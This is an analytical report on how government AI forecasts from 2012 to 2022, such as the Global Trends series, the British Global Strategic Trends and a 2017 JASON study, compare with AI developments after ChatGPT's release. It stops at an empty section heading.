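# How government forecasts of AI from 2012 to 2022 compare with what followed ChatGPT

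## What official forecasts of AI were and how they can be checked

Official foresight is published work by or for a government or an intergovernmental body on how the future may go. Between 2012 and 2022, artificial intelligence (AI) became one of its regular subjects. Intelligence analysts wrote about AI in reports on the world of 2035 or 2040, economists estimated how many jobs it could take over, and officials drafted laws to govern it. On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on almost any subject. Governments began to meet about the dangers of AI in November 2023, starting with a summit at Bletchley Park in England. By September 2026, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

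This report compares government forecasts from the decade before ChatGPT with the four years of events that followed. The comparison is mostly about whether anyone in or around government expected a single system to handle many kinds of work, and whether anyone expected governments to treat AI as a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a national or global scale, up to human extinction.

### Who writes these documents, and for whom

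Governments with organised foresight tend to have a small office for it near the centre. *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (School of International Futures, 2021), a study of eight countries for the UK Government Office for Science, found a central foresight unit in every country except the United States, where individual departments did the work. *Horizon scanning helping policy makers in an uncertain world* (2016), an article for civil servants, reported that every Whitehall department did some horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change.

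A trend report describes the large forces, such as population, climate and technology, that its authors expect to shape the next twenty years or so. The US National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies, has published one every four years since 1997, timed for the start of a presidential term. The seventh, *Global Trends 2040*, came out in March 2021. The British Ministry of Defence publishes its own series.

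Trend reports often include scenarios, which are invented but plausible futures. Scenarios have no probabilities attached because they are meant for testing plans. In *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science advises officials to write four scenarios and test a draft policy against each, to find out which parts of the policy work in all four and which need changing.

In a Delphi survey, the same experts answer the same questions at least twice and see the group's earlier answers between rounds. An expert with an unusual view can reconsider it or keep it without having to argue with a senior colleague. Japan's government has long used the method to forecast when particular technologies will arrive. These forecasts are unusually easy to check because they include the expected year.

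Expert panels work by discussion. A parliament, a ministry or a president's office appoints the members, who take evidence and sign a common text. The appointing body usually wants recommendations. Forecasts serve as supporting material and tend to be ones that every member could endorse.

Finance and labour ministries and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, commission estimates of jobs at risk so that they can plan for retraining and benefits. Many of these estimates are based on occupational exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. A job with 60% exposure might disappear, or the person doing it might get more work done, but readers can easily mistake the figure for a forecast of job loss.

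Emergency planners need a risk register, which is a government's list of dangers ranked by likelihood and impact over a fixed period. Officials leave a danger off the list if they think it too unlikely, too slow or too speculative to plan for within that period. A draft law can imply a forecast without stating one, because its drafters must decide what kinds of system to regulate. If they sort AI products by the one purpose each serves, they assume that products will continue to have a single purpose.

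### Narrow AI, general AI and what came between

Narrow AI is a system for one task or a small family of tasks, such as a chess program or a spam filter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Some documents define AGI as the ability to do every paid job at a human level, and others as something like a human mind, so a forecast of AGI only makes sense alongside the definition it uses.

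A large language model fits neither term well. It is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and its parameters are adjusted to make the right continuation slightly more probable. Its predictions become good after this is repeated over a large part of everything people have written. That text includes contracts, physics problems and computer code, and it is hard to predict the next line of a proof without learning something about proofs. As a result, people can use the model for many tasks nobody separately built it for. Policy documents now call such a system general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines by its ability to perform a wide variety of tasks.

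Scaling means improving a model by training it with more computing power, data and parameters. It matters for forecasting because, if a bigger version of the same design reliably works better, future progress depends partly on how much companies will spend, which an outsider can extrapolate. Bengio and colleagues report that scaling still worked in early 2026, though by then developers were also getting large gains by letting trained models use more computing power to answer.

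### What was public, and when

Any judgement on an official forecast depends on what its authors could have seen. These were the main public events:

- 2012: a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its method, deep learning (neural networks with many layers), took over the field.
- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one.
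- June 2017: researchers at Google described the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models.
- February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs. The company held back the full version for months, citing the risk of misuse.
- May 2020: OpenAI described GPT-3, which had about 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Given a few examples of a new task in plain text, it could often carry on and do the task.
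- 30 November 2022: ChatGPT.

An author writing in 2016 had seen only narrow AI systems, though some were brilliant. Evidence for general-purpose models was in print from the middle of 2020, ten months before *Global Trends 2040* came out. Public availability is a weak standard for what forecasters should have recognized, because many specialists read about GPT-3 and thought it a curiosity.

### What AI can do in late 2026

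In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a new version of its top model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing the model solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. In 30 hours it also put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to find, into a form that a computer can check line by line. Two months earlier OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI staff still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

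METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by what it calls the time horizon. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then run an AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself) on the same tasks. They fit a curve that gives the agent's chance of success based on how long a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists it as about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not give a reliable figure above 16 hours.

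AI looks less capable when tested on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Without human help, OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results vary widely by task. The agents succeed 79% of the time at checking on models in training but fail 75% of the time at complex code for running finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). In November, METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests and asked models to design new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful,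 though in a year the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% reliability, the task lengths people extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times those Google found. The benchmark results can still be accurate, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, whereas most jobs involve other people, half-remembered context and no clear marking. In old forecasts, "AI will pass the exam" and "AI will do the job" are therefore separate claims to check, and by late 2026 the first is often right even where the second is still wrong.

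Use of AI has spread very fast but unevenly. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, as CTV News noted in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, and added 300 million in the next seven months. It also has more than two million business customers. Bengio and colleagues found that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably still under 10% at the start of the year.

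### How to mark a forecast

A checkable claim is a statement about the future specific enough in content and date for a reader to mark it right or wrong. To find out whether a document contains any, and how much credit they deserve, it helps to ask:

- Did the authors name a capability, something a machine would be able to do?
- Did they give a date or a probability?
- Did they name a consequence, such as lost jobs, a new weapon or a new law?
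- What could they have known on the day of publication?

The first three answers determine whether a forecast can be judged. The fourth affects only how impressive or embarrassing the result is. A claim is right if the thing happened as described within the stated time, and wrong if the time ran out first or events have already ruled it out. It is not yet due if the date lies ahead and the matter is still open. Any other claim is too vague to judge, such as "AI will have profound effects on society in the coming decades", which almost any future would satisfy. An invented example of a claim that would be easy to judge is "By 2025 software will write school essays that teachers cannot tell from a pupil's".

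Forecasts stated as probabilities are harder to check. If experts gave an event a 20% chance and it happened, that alone doesn't show they were wrong. But a reader can take a batch of such forecasts and see whether about one in five of the events happened.

Hardly anyone has scored long-range technology forecasts, so there is little basis for deciding what a good score would be. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collects the few attempts. One group checked forecasts that named the year of an event. About 38 or 39% succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and 14% at eleven years or more. Another reviewer checked forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 and judged about 80% of those on computers and communications correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. The two results probably differ partly because naming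 the right year is harder than describing roughly what the world will have by a distant one. On this evidence, a government body that got the direction of AI right and the year wrong did about as well as forecasters usually do.

### "Foresight is not prediction"

Most people who write official foresight would object to checking it against what happened. The Government Office for Science separates futures thinking from forecasting. Forecasting models project past trends forward on the assumption that the system will keep working the same way, so they become unreliable as the world changes. Futures thinking explores what might happen, including changes to the system itself. In its foreword to *Global Trends*, the National Intelligence Council likewise says it is not offering a specific prediction of 2040, and describes the report's five scenarios as a way to widen readers' sense of what is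 possible. If a minister reads a scenario about a food crisis and builds up reserves, and the crisis never comes, the scenario has served its purpose and it would be silly to mark it wrong.

This is a good objection to marking scenarios one by one, but it is much weaker against the rest of the document, which sets out expectations. The council says in the same foreword that it can offer projections on technology, among other subjects, with "a reasonable degree of confidence", and that it chose to cover the trends likely to shape the world for decades. It also reviewed earlier editions for lessons and conceded that, although they had raised the possibility of a pandemic, it had lacked a full picture of how disruptive one could be.

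Foresight can also fail, even when a report disclaims prediction. The Government Office for Science illustrates foresight with a "cone of plausibility", a range of possible futures that widens with distance from the present. If the actual future lies outside every path a report describes, the report did not prepare its readers for it. So a report's choice of subjects and examples is evidence of what its authors expected. An omission is weaker evidence than a statement, because authors leave things out for lack of space or because the sponsor asked about something else. An omission is stronger evidence when the report discusses AI at length and gives only narrow examples.

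Checking whether a forecast was right is separate from checking whether anyone acted on it. The School of International Futures found that pandemics appeared in many foresight exercises before 2020, but governments failed to sustain attention or act.

### Hindsight and distant dates

In 2017, "natural language processing" covered translation, speech recognition and the sorting of customer emails, all of which already existed. A reader who has used ChatGPT may see the phrase in a list of technologies from that year and mistake it for a correct forecast. A forecast deserves credit only if it described something that products of the day could not do. Hindsight can also make readers too harsh, for example if they fault a 2016 paper for missing the transformer, which did not yet exist.

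Many official documents cover the period to 2040 or 2050. A claim that something will happen by 2040 may already have been proved right, but it usually can't be proved wrong until then, so the claims settled so far will include too many successes. A forecast that a technology will arrive by 2040 is correct if it arrives in 2024, but if experts named 2040 as the year they expected it, they were wrong by sixteen years.

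## Long-range trend reports and scenarios

Two governments published long-range trend reports often enough to show how their views of AI changed. The US National Intelligence Council published editions of *Global Trends* in December 2012, January 2017 and March 2021, and the British Ministry of Defence published *Global Strategic Trends* in 2014, 2018 and 2024. Both series also cover population, climate, economics and war, so they have limited space for AI.

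The two series are not fully independent. The National Intelligence Council's 2021 acknowledgements thank the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the Ministry of Defence unit that writes the British reports, along with foresight offices in Canada, Finland, Singapore and elsewhere. A miss common to both series should therefore probably count for rather less than two separate misses.

### Big data and robots, 2012 to 2014

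The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) came out within months of the ImageNet result, too soon for anyone to know where deep learning would lead. The council first paid academics to review the report's four earlier editions. It then held meetings at American universities, ran a public blog with more than 140 posts and took a draft to nearly 20 countries. For the technology section, its staff talked to scientists at NASA and at the Sandia and Oak Ridge national laboratories, and to entrepreneurs and consultants in Silicon Valley and Santa Fe.

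The council divided its subject into megatrends, which it expected in any scenario, and game-changers, whose course it thought much less certain. It classed technology as a game-changer and asked whether breakthroughs would come in time to raise productivity and relieve the strains of population growth, crowded cities and climate change. It therefore treated technology mainly as a possible solution to problems with other causes.

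The pages on information technology mainly cover big data, social networks and "smart cities", and mention AI by name only once. The council hoped that AI, data visualisation and better office practice would together get the right information to people without overwhelming them, but it considered it highly uncertain whether or how fast this would happen. It also thought that better data processing could make interactions with computers more humanlike and knowledge easier to use. In hindsight, these lines sound like a description of a chatbot, but they include no specific capability or date. The same pages mention natural language processing only as something internet companies already used.

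The council gave robots far more attention. It expected them to eliminate human labour entirely in some factories, displacing low-skilled and semi-skilled workers. Outside industry, it thought the main obstacle was robots' limited intelligence, which made them bad at handling surprises, unfamiliar surroundings and people. It thought that robots caring for the sick and the old would become more autonomous but still do only specialised jobs, such as helping in surgery. That has held up well so far. But the council wrongly expected automation to start with routine physical work and move on to more skilled work as robots became more intelligent. By 2026, a computer could draft a contract much more reliably than a robot could dress a patient.

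Some of the council's claims about vehicles are specific enough to check. It wrote that by 2030 unmanned aircraft would routinely monitor conflicts, enforce no-fly zones and survey borders. The prediction about conflicts came true early, as both sides in the war in Ukraine have kept drones over the front since 2022. The council's claim that self-driving cars "could begin to" ease congestion and reduce accidents is too hedged to be proved wrong.

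The fifth edition of *Global Strategic Trends* (2014), which looks out to 2045, has a similar emphasis. It predicts that robots will be as common in 2045 as computers were in 2014. It says machines might replace enough workers to cause mass unemployment and unrest. Some countries might also replace large numbers of soldiers with robots, though it predicts that people will still make the military decisions, at least in the West. None of these forecasts is due for another nineteen years. Judging them will also depend on what counts as a robot, which the report defines as a machine that can carry out complex tasks without directly involving a human operator. An AI agent that writes software all night arguably fits that definition, though it is plainly not what the definition was meant to describe.

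### AI by name, 2017 and 2018

In January 2017, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, the National Intelligence Council listed AI among the main trends in *Paradox of Progress*, the new edition of its trends report. The council had consulted more than 2,500 people in some 35 countries. It warned that automation and AI threatened to change industries faster than economies could adjust, which might put people out of work and close off poor countries' usual route to development. The council explained how these harms could arise but did not estimate when they would happen or how large they would be.

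The edition's three scenarios are about how people organise themselves, and none depends on how capable AI becomes. In "Islands" national economies turn inwards, in "Orbits" great powers compete for spheres of influence, and in "Communities" local governments and private groups take over some of the state's work.

The sixth British edition, *The Future Starts Today* (2018), covers the period to 2050. The Ministry of Defence commissioned more than 70 papers for it and ran a crowd survey in which people rated trends by impact and uncertainty. The report deliberately assigned no probabilities to the developments it described. Planners could use the impact ratings to judge how much a development would matter if it came, but not how likely it was or how soon it might come, which were the harder questions with AI.

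The edition contains one easily checked claim about AI, that 30% of jobs in investment and retail banking would probably be automated "in the next few years". Vikram Pandit, a former head of Citigroup, had already told an interviewer in September 2017 that 30% of bank jobs could disappear within five years.

Eight years later the claim looks wrong. Britain's finance and insurance firms had about 1.1 million jobs in 2018 and roughly as many in 2024. Over the same period JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, grew from about 256,000 employees to about 317,000. The British total is better evidence, even though it includes insurers, because JPMorgan grew partly by taking business from rivals and buying them. British banks also closed thousands of branches in those years, so the work of retail banking changed a lot.

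The authors wrote about a share of jobs, and on the ordinary reading those jobs should have gone by about 2023. A defender of the claim could say that "automated" need not mean "abolished", and that software now does much of what bank staff did in 2018. But if the authors meant tasks, they left readers with no way to tell. They expected too much, too soon, from the AI of 2018, whereas the literature mostly expected too little. They also did not anticipate the kind of AI that arrived in 2022.

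### The AI figure in *Global Trends 2040*

By March 2021, AI had its own passage in the *Technology* chapter of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, one of the report's four chapters on "structural forces". The council defined AI as machines showing "cognition and creative problem solving" and described a range from narrow AI to AGI, which it illustrated in a figure called "Trajectory of Artificial Intelligence".

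One axis of the figure marks the decades from 1970 to 2060. The other shows "machine intelligence" and has no units. Narrow AI, labeled as systems that perform one specific task, has six examples: airplane autopilot, antilock brakes, email spam filters, voice recognition, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. AGI has the label "match or exceed human capability and intelligence", and according to a note, its emergence and capability are unclear.

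The figure oddly puts antilock brakes on the same line as face-recognition programs. An antilock brake follows a fixed rule, releasing and reapplying pressure when a wheel is about to lock, while a face-recognition program learns from many photographs how to tell faces apart. Grouping them makes the history of AI look like a slow accumulation of gadgets, one task at a time. The figure doesn't show the change that mattered most for forecasting, which was that the same learning method had started to work on one problem after another.

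All six examples in the figure existed in 2021, though autonomous vehicles were mostly still on trial. The only item after them is AGI. The figure includes no language model, although GPT-3 had been public knowledge for ten months. The council described a range from narrow to general AI, which left room for systems in between, but it gave no examples of them. A policymaker who relied on the figure would have expected more single-purpose tools, followed perhaps one day by a machine with a human-like mind. ChatGPT, released twenty months later, could write a sonnet, explain a tax form and debug a program, but still made mistakes that a child would not make.

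The note on AGI is harder to fault. It makes no prediction that can be checked, but experts in 2021 disagreed by decades about when AGI would come, so "unclear" was a fair summary of their opinions. However, the council wrote as if uncertainty about AGI left nothing to say about systems that were more capable than those of 2021 but short of AGI.

The report speculates more about what biology might do by 2040 than about AI. A few pages later, a table lists ten applications of advanced biotechnology, with benefits and risks for each. They include growing human-compatible organs in animals, selecting and modifying embryos for a range of traits, and storing data in DNA. The equivalent illustration for AI shows things that readers already used in their cars and email.

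### Machine-made text

*Global Trends 2040* never mentions language models or programs that write, even in the text that the figure summarizes, though three passages come close.

In the first, on the information environment, the council predicted that algorithms and social media platforms "will produce content" that could come to have more political and social effect than expertise, and that power would go to those who generate content and those who decide who sees it. The council was describing social media feeds, which were already in wide use, though out of context the prediction looks like a forecast of generative AI. The algorithms in the passage "curate and distill massive amounts of data", and the following sentences are about platforms that push people towards others who share their views.

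The second is a box headed "AI-Powered Propaganda", in which the council wrote that propagandists could use AI, networks of connected devices and other tools to tailor messages to large audiences, predict their reactions and adjust the messages almost in real time. This is closer, because language models are good at adapting a message to each reader as the reader responds. But the council described the technique in terms of consumer data and marketing, with AI used to choose whom to target and when. It never suggested that AI might also write the message or hold the conversation.

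In the third passage, the council warned of "deep fakes", realistic fake recordings made with AI, and of synthetic media that could distort the truth on a scale far beyond the disinformation of 2021. It gave video manipulation as an example.

In its passage on AI, the council said the technology would improve healthcare, transport, personalised education, software for everyday tasks and crop yields by 2040. It also said AI would benefit "almost every aspect of life", which is too vague to assess. Of the listed items, personalised education is the closest to a capability that was new in 2021, but the council did not say what a machine would do in a lesson.

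### What the council saw coming

The council was right about the direction of synthetic media. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the state's primary. Deepfakes had been on the internet since 2017, however, so the council was describing a technology that already existed. Its bolder claim was that synthetic media could destabilise whole societies, and nothing by late 2026 clearly shows that it has.

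The council was also right to treat AI as part of the rivalry between the United States and China. It called the race for technological dominance "inextricably intertwined" with that rivalry, and thought new technological leaders might emerge in the 2030s. It reasonably argued that a state-led economy could direct money and data more easily but might lack the benefits of an open and competitive one. At the end of 2026, American companies had the strongest public models. Chinese companies had the best models that anyone can download and run, which were some months behind the American ones. The contest has therefore been close, as the council expected, but it is too early to judge the outcome because the forecast concerned the 2030s.

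The council was less accurate about what the contest would be over. It listed talent, knowledge and markets as the core elements of technological supremacy. Under the heading "Data Will Be King", it predicted an advantage for institutions already investing in ways to acquire, classify, store and sell data. Language models do need enormous amounts of data, but the developers of the early ones took most of it from the public internet, which was open to nearly everyone. Computing power was harder to get. The council listed increases in computing capability, data and fast communications as the three things that enabled AI, but did not single out computing power as something countries might fight over. Nineteen months after the report was published, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

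The council's 2021 view of large companies, which reversed its 2012 view, has aged better. In 2012 the council wondered whether Facebook would stay dominant for even five years, and suggested that future social networks might be "anarchic collectives" with no company behind them. In 2021 it described "superstar" firms that dominate their markets worldwide because they have high fixed costs, low marginal costs, and products that become more useful as more people use them. It expected those conditions to last for two decades, and governments to respond by regulating such firms like public utilities or breaking them up. It also said that large technology companies already had more reach and influence than some states.

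The cost argument fits language models very well, though the council did not have them in mind. Training a leading model is very expensive but answering one more question costs very little, which favours companies that can raise the money and spread the cost over hundreds of millions of users. The council was only partly right about which companies these would be, since OpenAI and Anthropic were small organisations in 2021 and would not have counted as superstar firms.

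The council also changed its mind about whose work was at risk. In 2012 it worried about factory workers, but in 2021 it wrote that automation might increasingly affect doctors, lawyers, engineers and university teachers. That was a good forecast, and most people in those professions would not have made it at the time. However, it rested on a general expectation that AI would move into higher-paid work, and the council did not explain what kind of system would do this.

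In the last paragraph of the technology chapter, under the heading "Existential Risks", the council wrote that technological advances may increase the number of threats that could damage life on a global scale, and gave as examples "runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons, or nuclear war". It called these "anthropomorphic" risks, presumably meaning anthropogenic, or caused by people. It described them as improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, and recommended identifying them and working out countermeasures in advance.

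This was new for the series. In 2012 the council had listed eight "black swans", single events that would cause great disruption. They included a severe pandemic, a solar storm, a nuclear war and the collapse of the European Union, but not AI. By 2021, before ChatGPT and more than two and a half years before the Bletchley summit, the council had named AI alongside nuclear war in a public document.

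*Global Trends 2040* mentions runaway AI only in a list, which is not much of a forecast. It does not explain what a runaway AI would be, how it might come about or who ought to watch for it, and it gives no date. Nor does it predict that governments would take the danger seriously, which is a separate claim and the one that events after 2022 bear out. The report returns to nuclear war repeatedly and includes a box on the growing chance that someone will use a nuclear weapon. It also discusses AI repeatedly, but otherwise only as a tool that people use for surveillance, war or terrorism.

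### Five scenarios without an AI question

The council could have used the report's scenarios to explore a possibility it thought unlikely, since a scenario doesn't have to be a prediction. It built its five scenarios from three questions: how severe the coming global challenges are, how states and other actors deal with one another, and what states prioritize.

None of these is about technology, so AI's progress does not set any of the five worlds apart from the others. AI appears by name in two of them. In "Renaissance of Democracies", the United States and its allies lead in AI and other technologies by the mid-2030s, and AI contributes to an economic boom. In "Separate Silos", where world trade has broken into blocs, advances in AI, energy and 3D printing help some blocs get by. In "A World Adrift", technology fails to provide solutions. The most radical scenario, "Tragedy and Mobilization",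 begins with a global famine after fisheries and harvests fail.

The three questions are reasonable ones for a body that advises on foreign policy. But none of the five worlds of 2040 covers what a government should do if machines became able to do a large part of its citizens' mental work. Judged by the cone of plausibility, this is a worse failure than the figure. The council could easily have written a sixth scenario about a milder version of this possibility, which it had raised itself. It expected AI to create jobs on balance, but in a box headed "Could 2040 Be Jobless?" it noted that some economists wondered whether fast-improving machines could cause more persistent job losses.

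### How the method shaped the forecasts

Most of what the council did well came from extending trends. In the regional tables at the end of *Global Trends 2040*, the council claimed moderate confidence in its twenty-year figures for population and age, because it had extrapolated them directly from existing birth and death rates. It claimed less confidence in its figures for urban growth, income and readiness for the digital economy, which depend more on human choices. Everyone who will be over 20 in 2040 had already been born when the council wrote, but it had no comparable facts from which to forecast AI.

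The council based its AI forecasts on the past anyway, usually by analogy. It wrote that, "judging from past episodes", new technologies would probably create more jobs than they destroyed over twenty years. It expected any productivity gains to appear slowly, as they had with electricity and information technology. These may turn out to be good guesses, but the analogies depend on AI being like earlier technologies, and readers most needed to know whether it was.

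Extending someone else's trend line carries a further risk, because a published number can look firmer in an official report than it did at the source. This happened with the 30% of banking jobs, and the number of connected devices is a similar case. The council cited a projection of 64 billion devices by 2025, up from 10 billion in 2018, to support its central picture of 2040 as a "hyperconnected world". IoT Analytics, a market research firm, counted about 21 billion in 2025. Part of the gap may come from how devices are counted, since definitions vary and the council itself gave a figure of more than 20 billion for 2020.

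The academics who reviewed the council's first four editions told it that it had predicted the direction of change correctly but not the speed. It had foreseen China's rise, for example, but China rose faster each time than it expected. The council reported in 2012 that the reviewers had concluded it tended "toward underestimation of the rates of change". By 2021 it had accepted this in general terms, writing that technologies that once took decades to mature now took years, but it did not apply the lesson to any particular ability of AI.

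Consultation had the subtler effect of favouring claims that many readers would accept. The council talked to high-school students in Washington, civil society groups in Africa, business leaders in Asia and dozens of scholars, then revised its drafts in response to comments from inside and outside government. It wanted arguments "grounded in data and appropriately caveated". This process is good for catching errors, but reviewers accept a sentence about rivalry with China more easily than one about a text-predicting program that specialists were still arguing over. A crowd survey like the British one of 2018 has a similar tendency, because averaging the ratings hides those of the few people who know something the rest do not.

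The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because the council has not published its drafts. The council did have expert advice. In the acknowledgements it thanks, among others, Jason Matheny, who had founded a centre at Georgetown University to study AI and security, and James Manyika, who had led research on automation at the consulting firm McKinsey. The text does not mention language models, whether or not either of them raised the subject. The line about runaway AI remained, which suggests that wide consultation does not always remove an unusual idea, but may reduce it to a brief mention that nobody objects to.

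Timing is only a partial excuse. The work took about three years, so much of the research must have been complete before OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. But the council could still add material it thought important. The pandemic also arrived late in the project, and the council included a three-page essay on it with a count of deaths up to early 2021.

The report's structure probably mattered as much as any of this. The council put AI into a chapter on technology, as one of eight technologies that feed into the hyperconnected world, and then asked how technology would affect everything else. It concluded that emerging technologies were "likely to aggravate and amplify" developments with other causes. In the report, AI therefore makes propaganda more precise, surveillance cheaper, war faster and ageing workforces more productive. Each of these effects is plausible, and several have happened.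 But a report organized this way has no natural place for a development that starts with AI itself, such as a private company releasing a product that 100 million people use within months.

### The two series after ChatGPT

The British Ministry of Defence published the seventh edition in its series, *Global Strategic Trends: Out to 2055*, in September 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release. It lists six drivers of change and covers AI under "technological advances and connectivity". The other five are competition between powers, economic and energy change, population, climate, and inequality. Although general-purpose models were well known by then, the report keeps the earlier arrangement, in which technology is one force among several and AI is part of technology.

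The American series, *Global Trends*, was due for a new edition at the start of the presidential term in January 2025, but none came out. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced the closure of the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the council that wrote the series. Her office said a draft of the new edition had broken the professional standards for intelligence analysis and promoted a political agenda against the president's priorities. *Global Trends 2040* remains the latest edition, and the council has never published a correction to its AI figure.

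## Expert panels and commissions on the state of AI

Trend reports such as *Global Trends* cover the whole world, so much of their information about AI is secondhand. Governments can also consult specialists directly, as panels in Washington and London did between 2016 and 2021. These panels tended to begin by dividing AI into narrow and general. They explained the systems of the day well, including how those systems failed, but their forecasts were poor, mainly because the technology that arrived in 2022 was neither narrow nor general as they used the terms.

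### What the Pentagon asked JASON

JASON is a group of academics that has advised the US Defense Department since 1960. It has about 50 members and began mostly with physics, according to a 2019 article by Matt Novak that the blogger plawiuk reposted. In 2016 the department's research office commissioned JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The report lists everyone who briefed the group, but not the members who wrote it.

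The sponsor was mainly interested in general intelligence. In its statement of work, it observed that robots and self-driving cars did reasonably well in orderly settings but poorly in the open, uncertain ones that matter to soldiers. It concluded that the department needed a science of AGI and asked whether one was within reach.

Asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed for a general system that acquires knowledge, JASON answered "Generally speaking, no", because AI was still advancing one domain at a time. It said that deep learning worked in some open settings, such as city driving, but not because anyone had created elements of general reasoning and planning. JASON also found that nobody understood human social thinking well enough to design systems that users would trust, and that methods for verifying that these systems would do what people wanted were still immature.

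JASON described AGI as a small research area with far more publicity than results. It advised the department to keep its spending on it "modest" and put more into AI that helps people do their work. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk had recently warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. JASON wrote that most computer scientists considered such claims "at best uninformed".

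### Did general ability need its own field?

JASON's case against expecting AGI soon can be set out like this:

- AI research is about specific tasks, whereas AGI research seeks general cognitive ability, including the ability to hold long-term goals.
- The great advances since 2010 came from deep learning, which people apply to one task at a time, usually with a large set of labelled examples.
- General ability will have to come from the separate field that is trying to build it.
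- That field shows no sign of a revolution.
- Therefore AGI is not close, and the department should not spend much on it.

JASON's conclusion depends on a premise it never quite states, that general ability must come from the AGI field. If deep learning could become general by itself, the state of that field would hardly matter. JASON comes closest to stating the premise when it says that the technologies behind the AI boom may affect AGI "only modestly".

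That is roughly what happened. OpenAI built a broadly capable system by making a text predictor much bigger, and researchers who had spent decades designing architectures for general intelligence contributed little to it.

A single training task could produce such breadth because predicting the next word requires no human labelling. The text already contains the right answer, so almost any writing on any subject can serve as training material. In 2016, networks usually learned to recognise animals from large numbers of pictures that people had labelled, and those labels were no help in teaching a network to translate German.

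JASON described this method in a passage on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of it. To train a language model, it explained, one can feed in a sentence word by word and supply the next word as the correct output. The network could then use the resulting memory to translate the sentence or answer questions about it. Apart from the network design, this is how OpenAI trained GPT-3. JASON also pointed out that any data set is a labelled one for an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, but it did not apply this idea to language. In its findings, JASON wrote that deep networks depend on large labelled data sets, with a few exceptions "in special cases", and language models are not among those exceptions.

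One passage contradicts the main argument. JASON printed a photograph of a street musician and asked whether a passer-by would put money in the musician's tip bag. No machine could discuss that question in 2016. JASON saw no clear line between existing computer vision and tasks like this, which might seem to need general intelligence. The group thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning would manage the question, given data on a wide enough range of human activity. This is the best forecast in the report. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could discuss photographs in this way.

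JASON also understood much of the logic of scaling. It wrote that accuracy improves with bigger networks and bigger training sets, that the two should grow together, and that doubling both would quadruple the training time. This means that the computation needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. But JASON took the amount of computation then used for training as given. Researchers at the time sized their networks to train within two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for this work, and JASON put a typical training run at between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations. It looked to better chip designs and more efficient networks for further gains, and warned that chip manufacturing technology was improving much more slowly than it once had.

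OpenAI simply used far more chips. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of a word. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens of training text, that gives:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

This is about 300 times the top of JASON's range, and would have taken roughly a thousand years on the single GPU that JASON used for its estimates. JASON had evidence that using more chips would work. It cited a paper by researchers at the Chinese company Baidu, who had found that training sped up in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 128. The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, later led research at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic.

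JASON also had a historical reason to be sceptical. In 1997 the *New York Times* had suggested that a computer able to beat a human champion at Go would be a sign of real intelligence. AlphaGo later did so with deep networks and a great deal of search, but it could do nothing else. JASON correctly concluded that spectacular success at a task doesn't show general ability. But if people keep naming tasks, like Go, that supposedly require general intelligence, and ordinary methods keep solving them, then those methods may be enough for more tasks than people suppose.

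JASON's mistake was to treat the way people used deep learning in 2016 as a limit on what deep learning could become.

### The defence from autonomy

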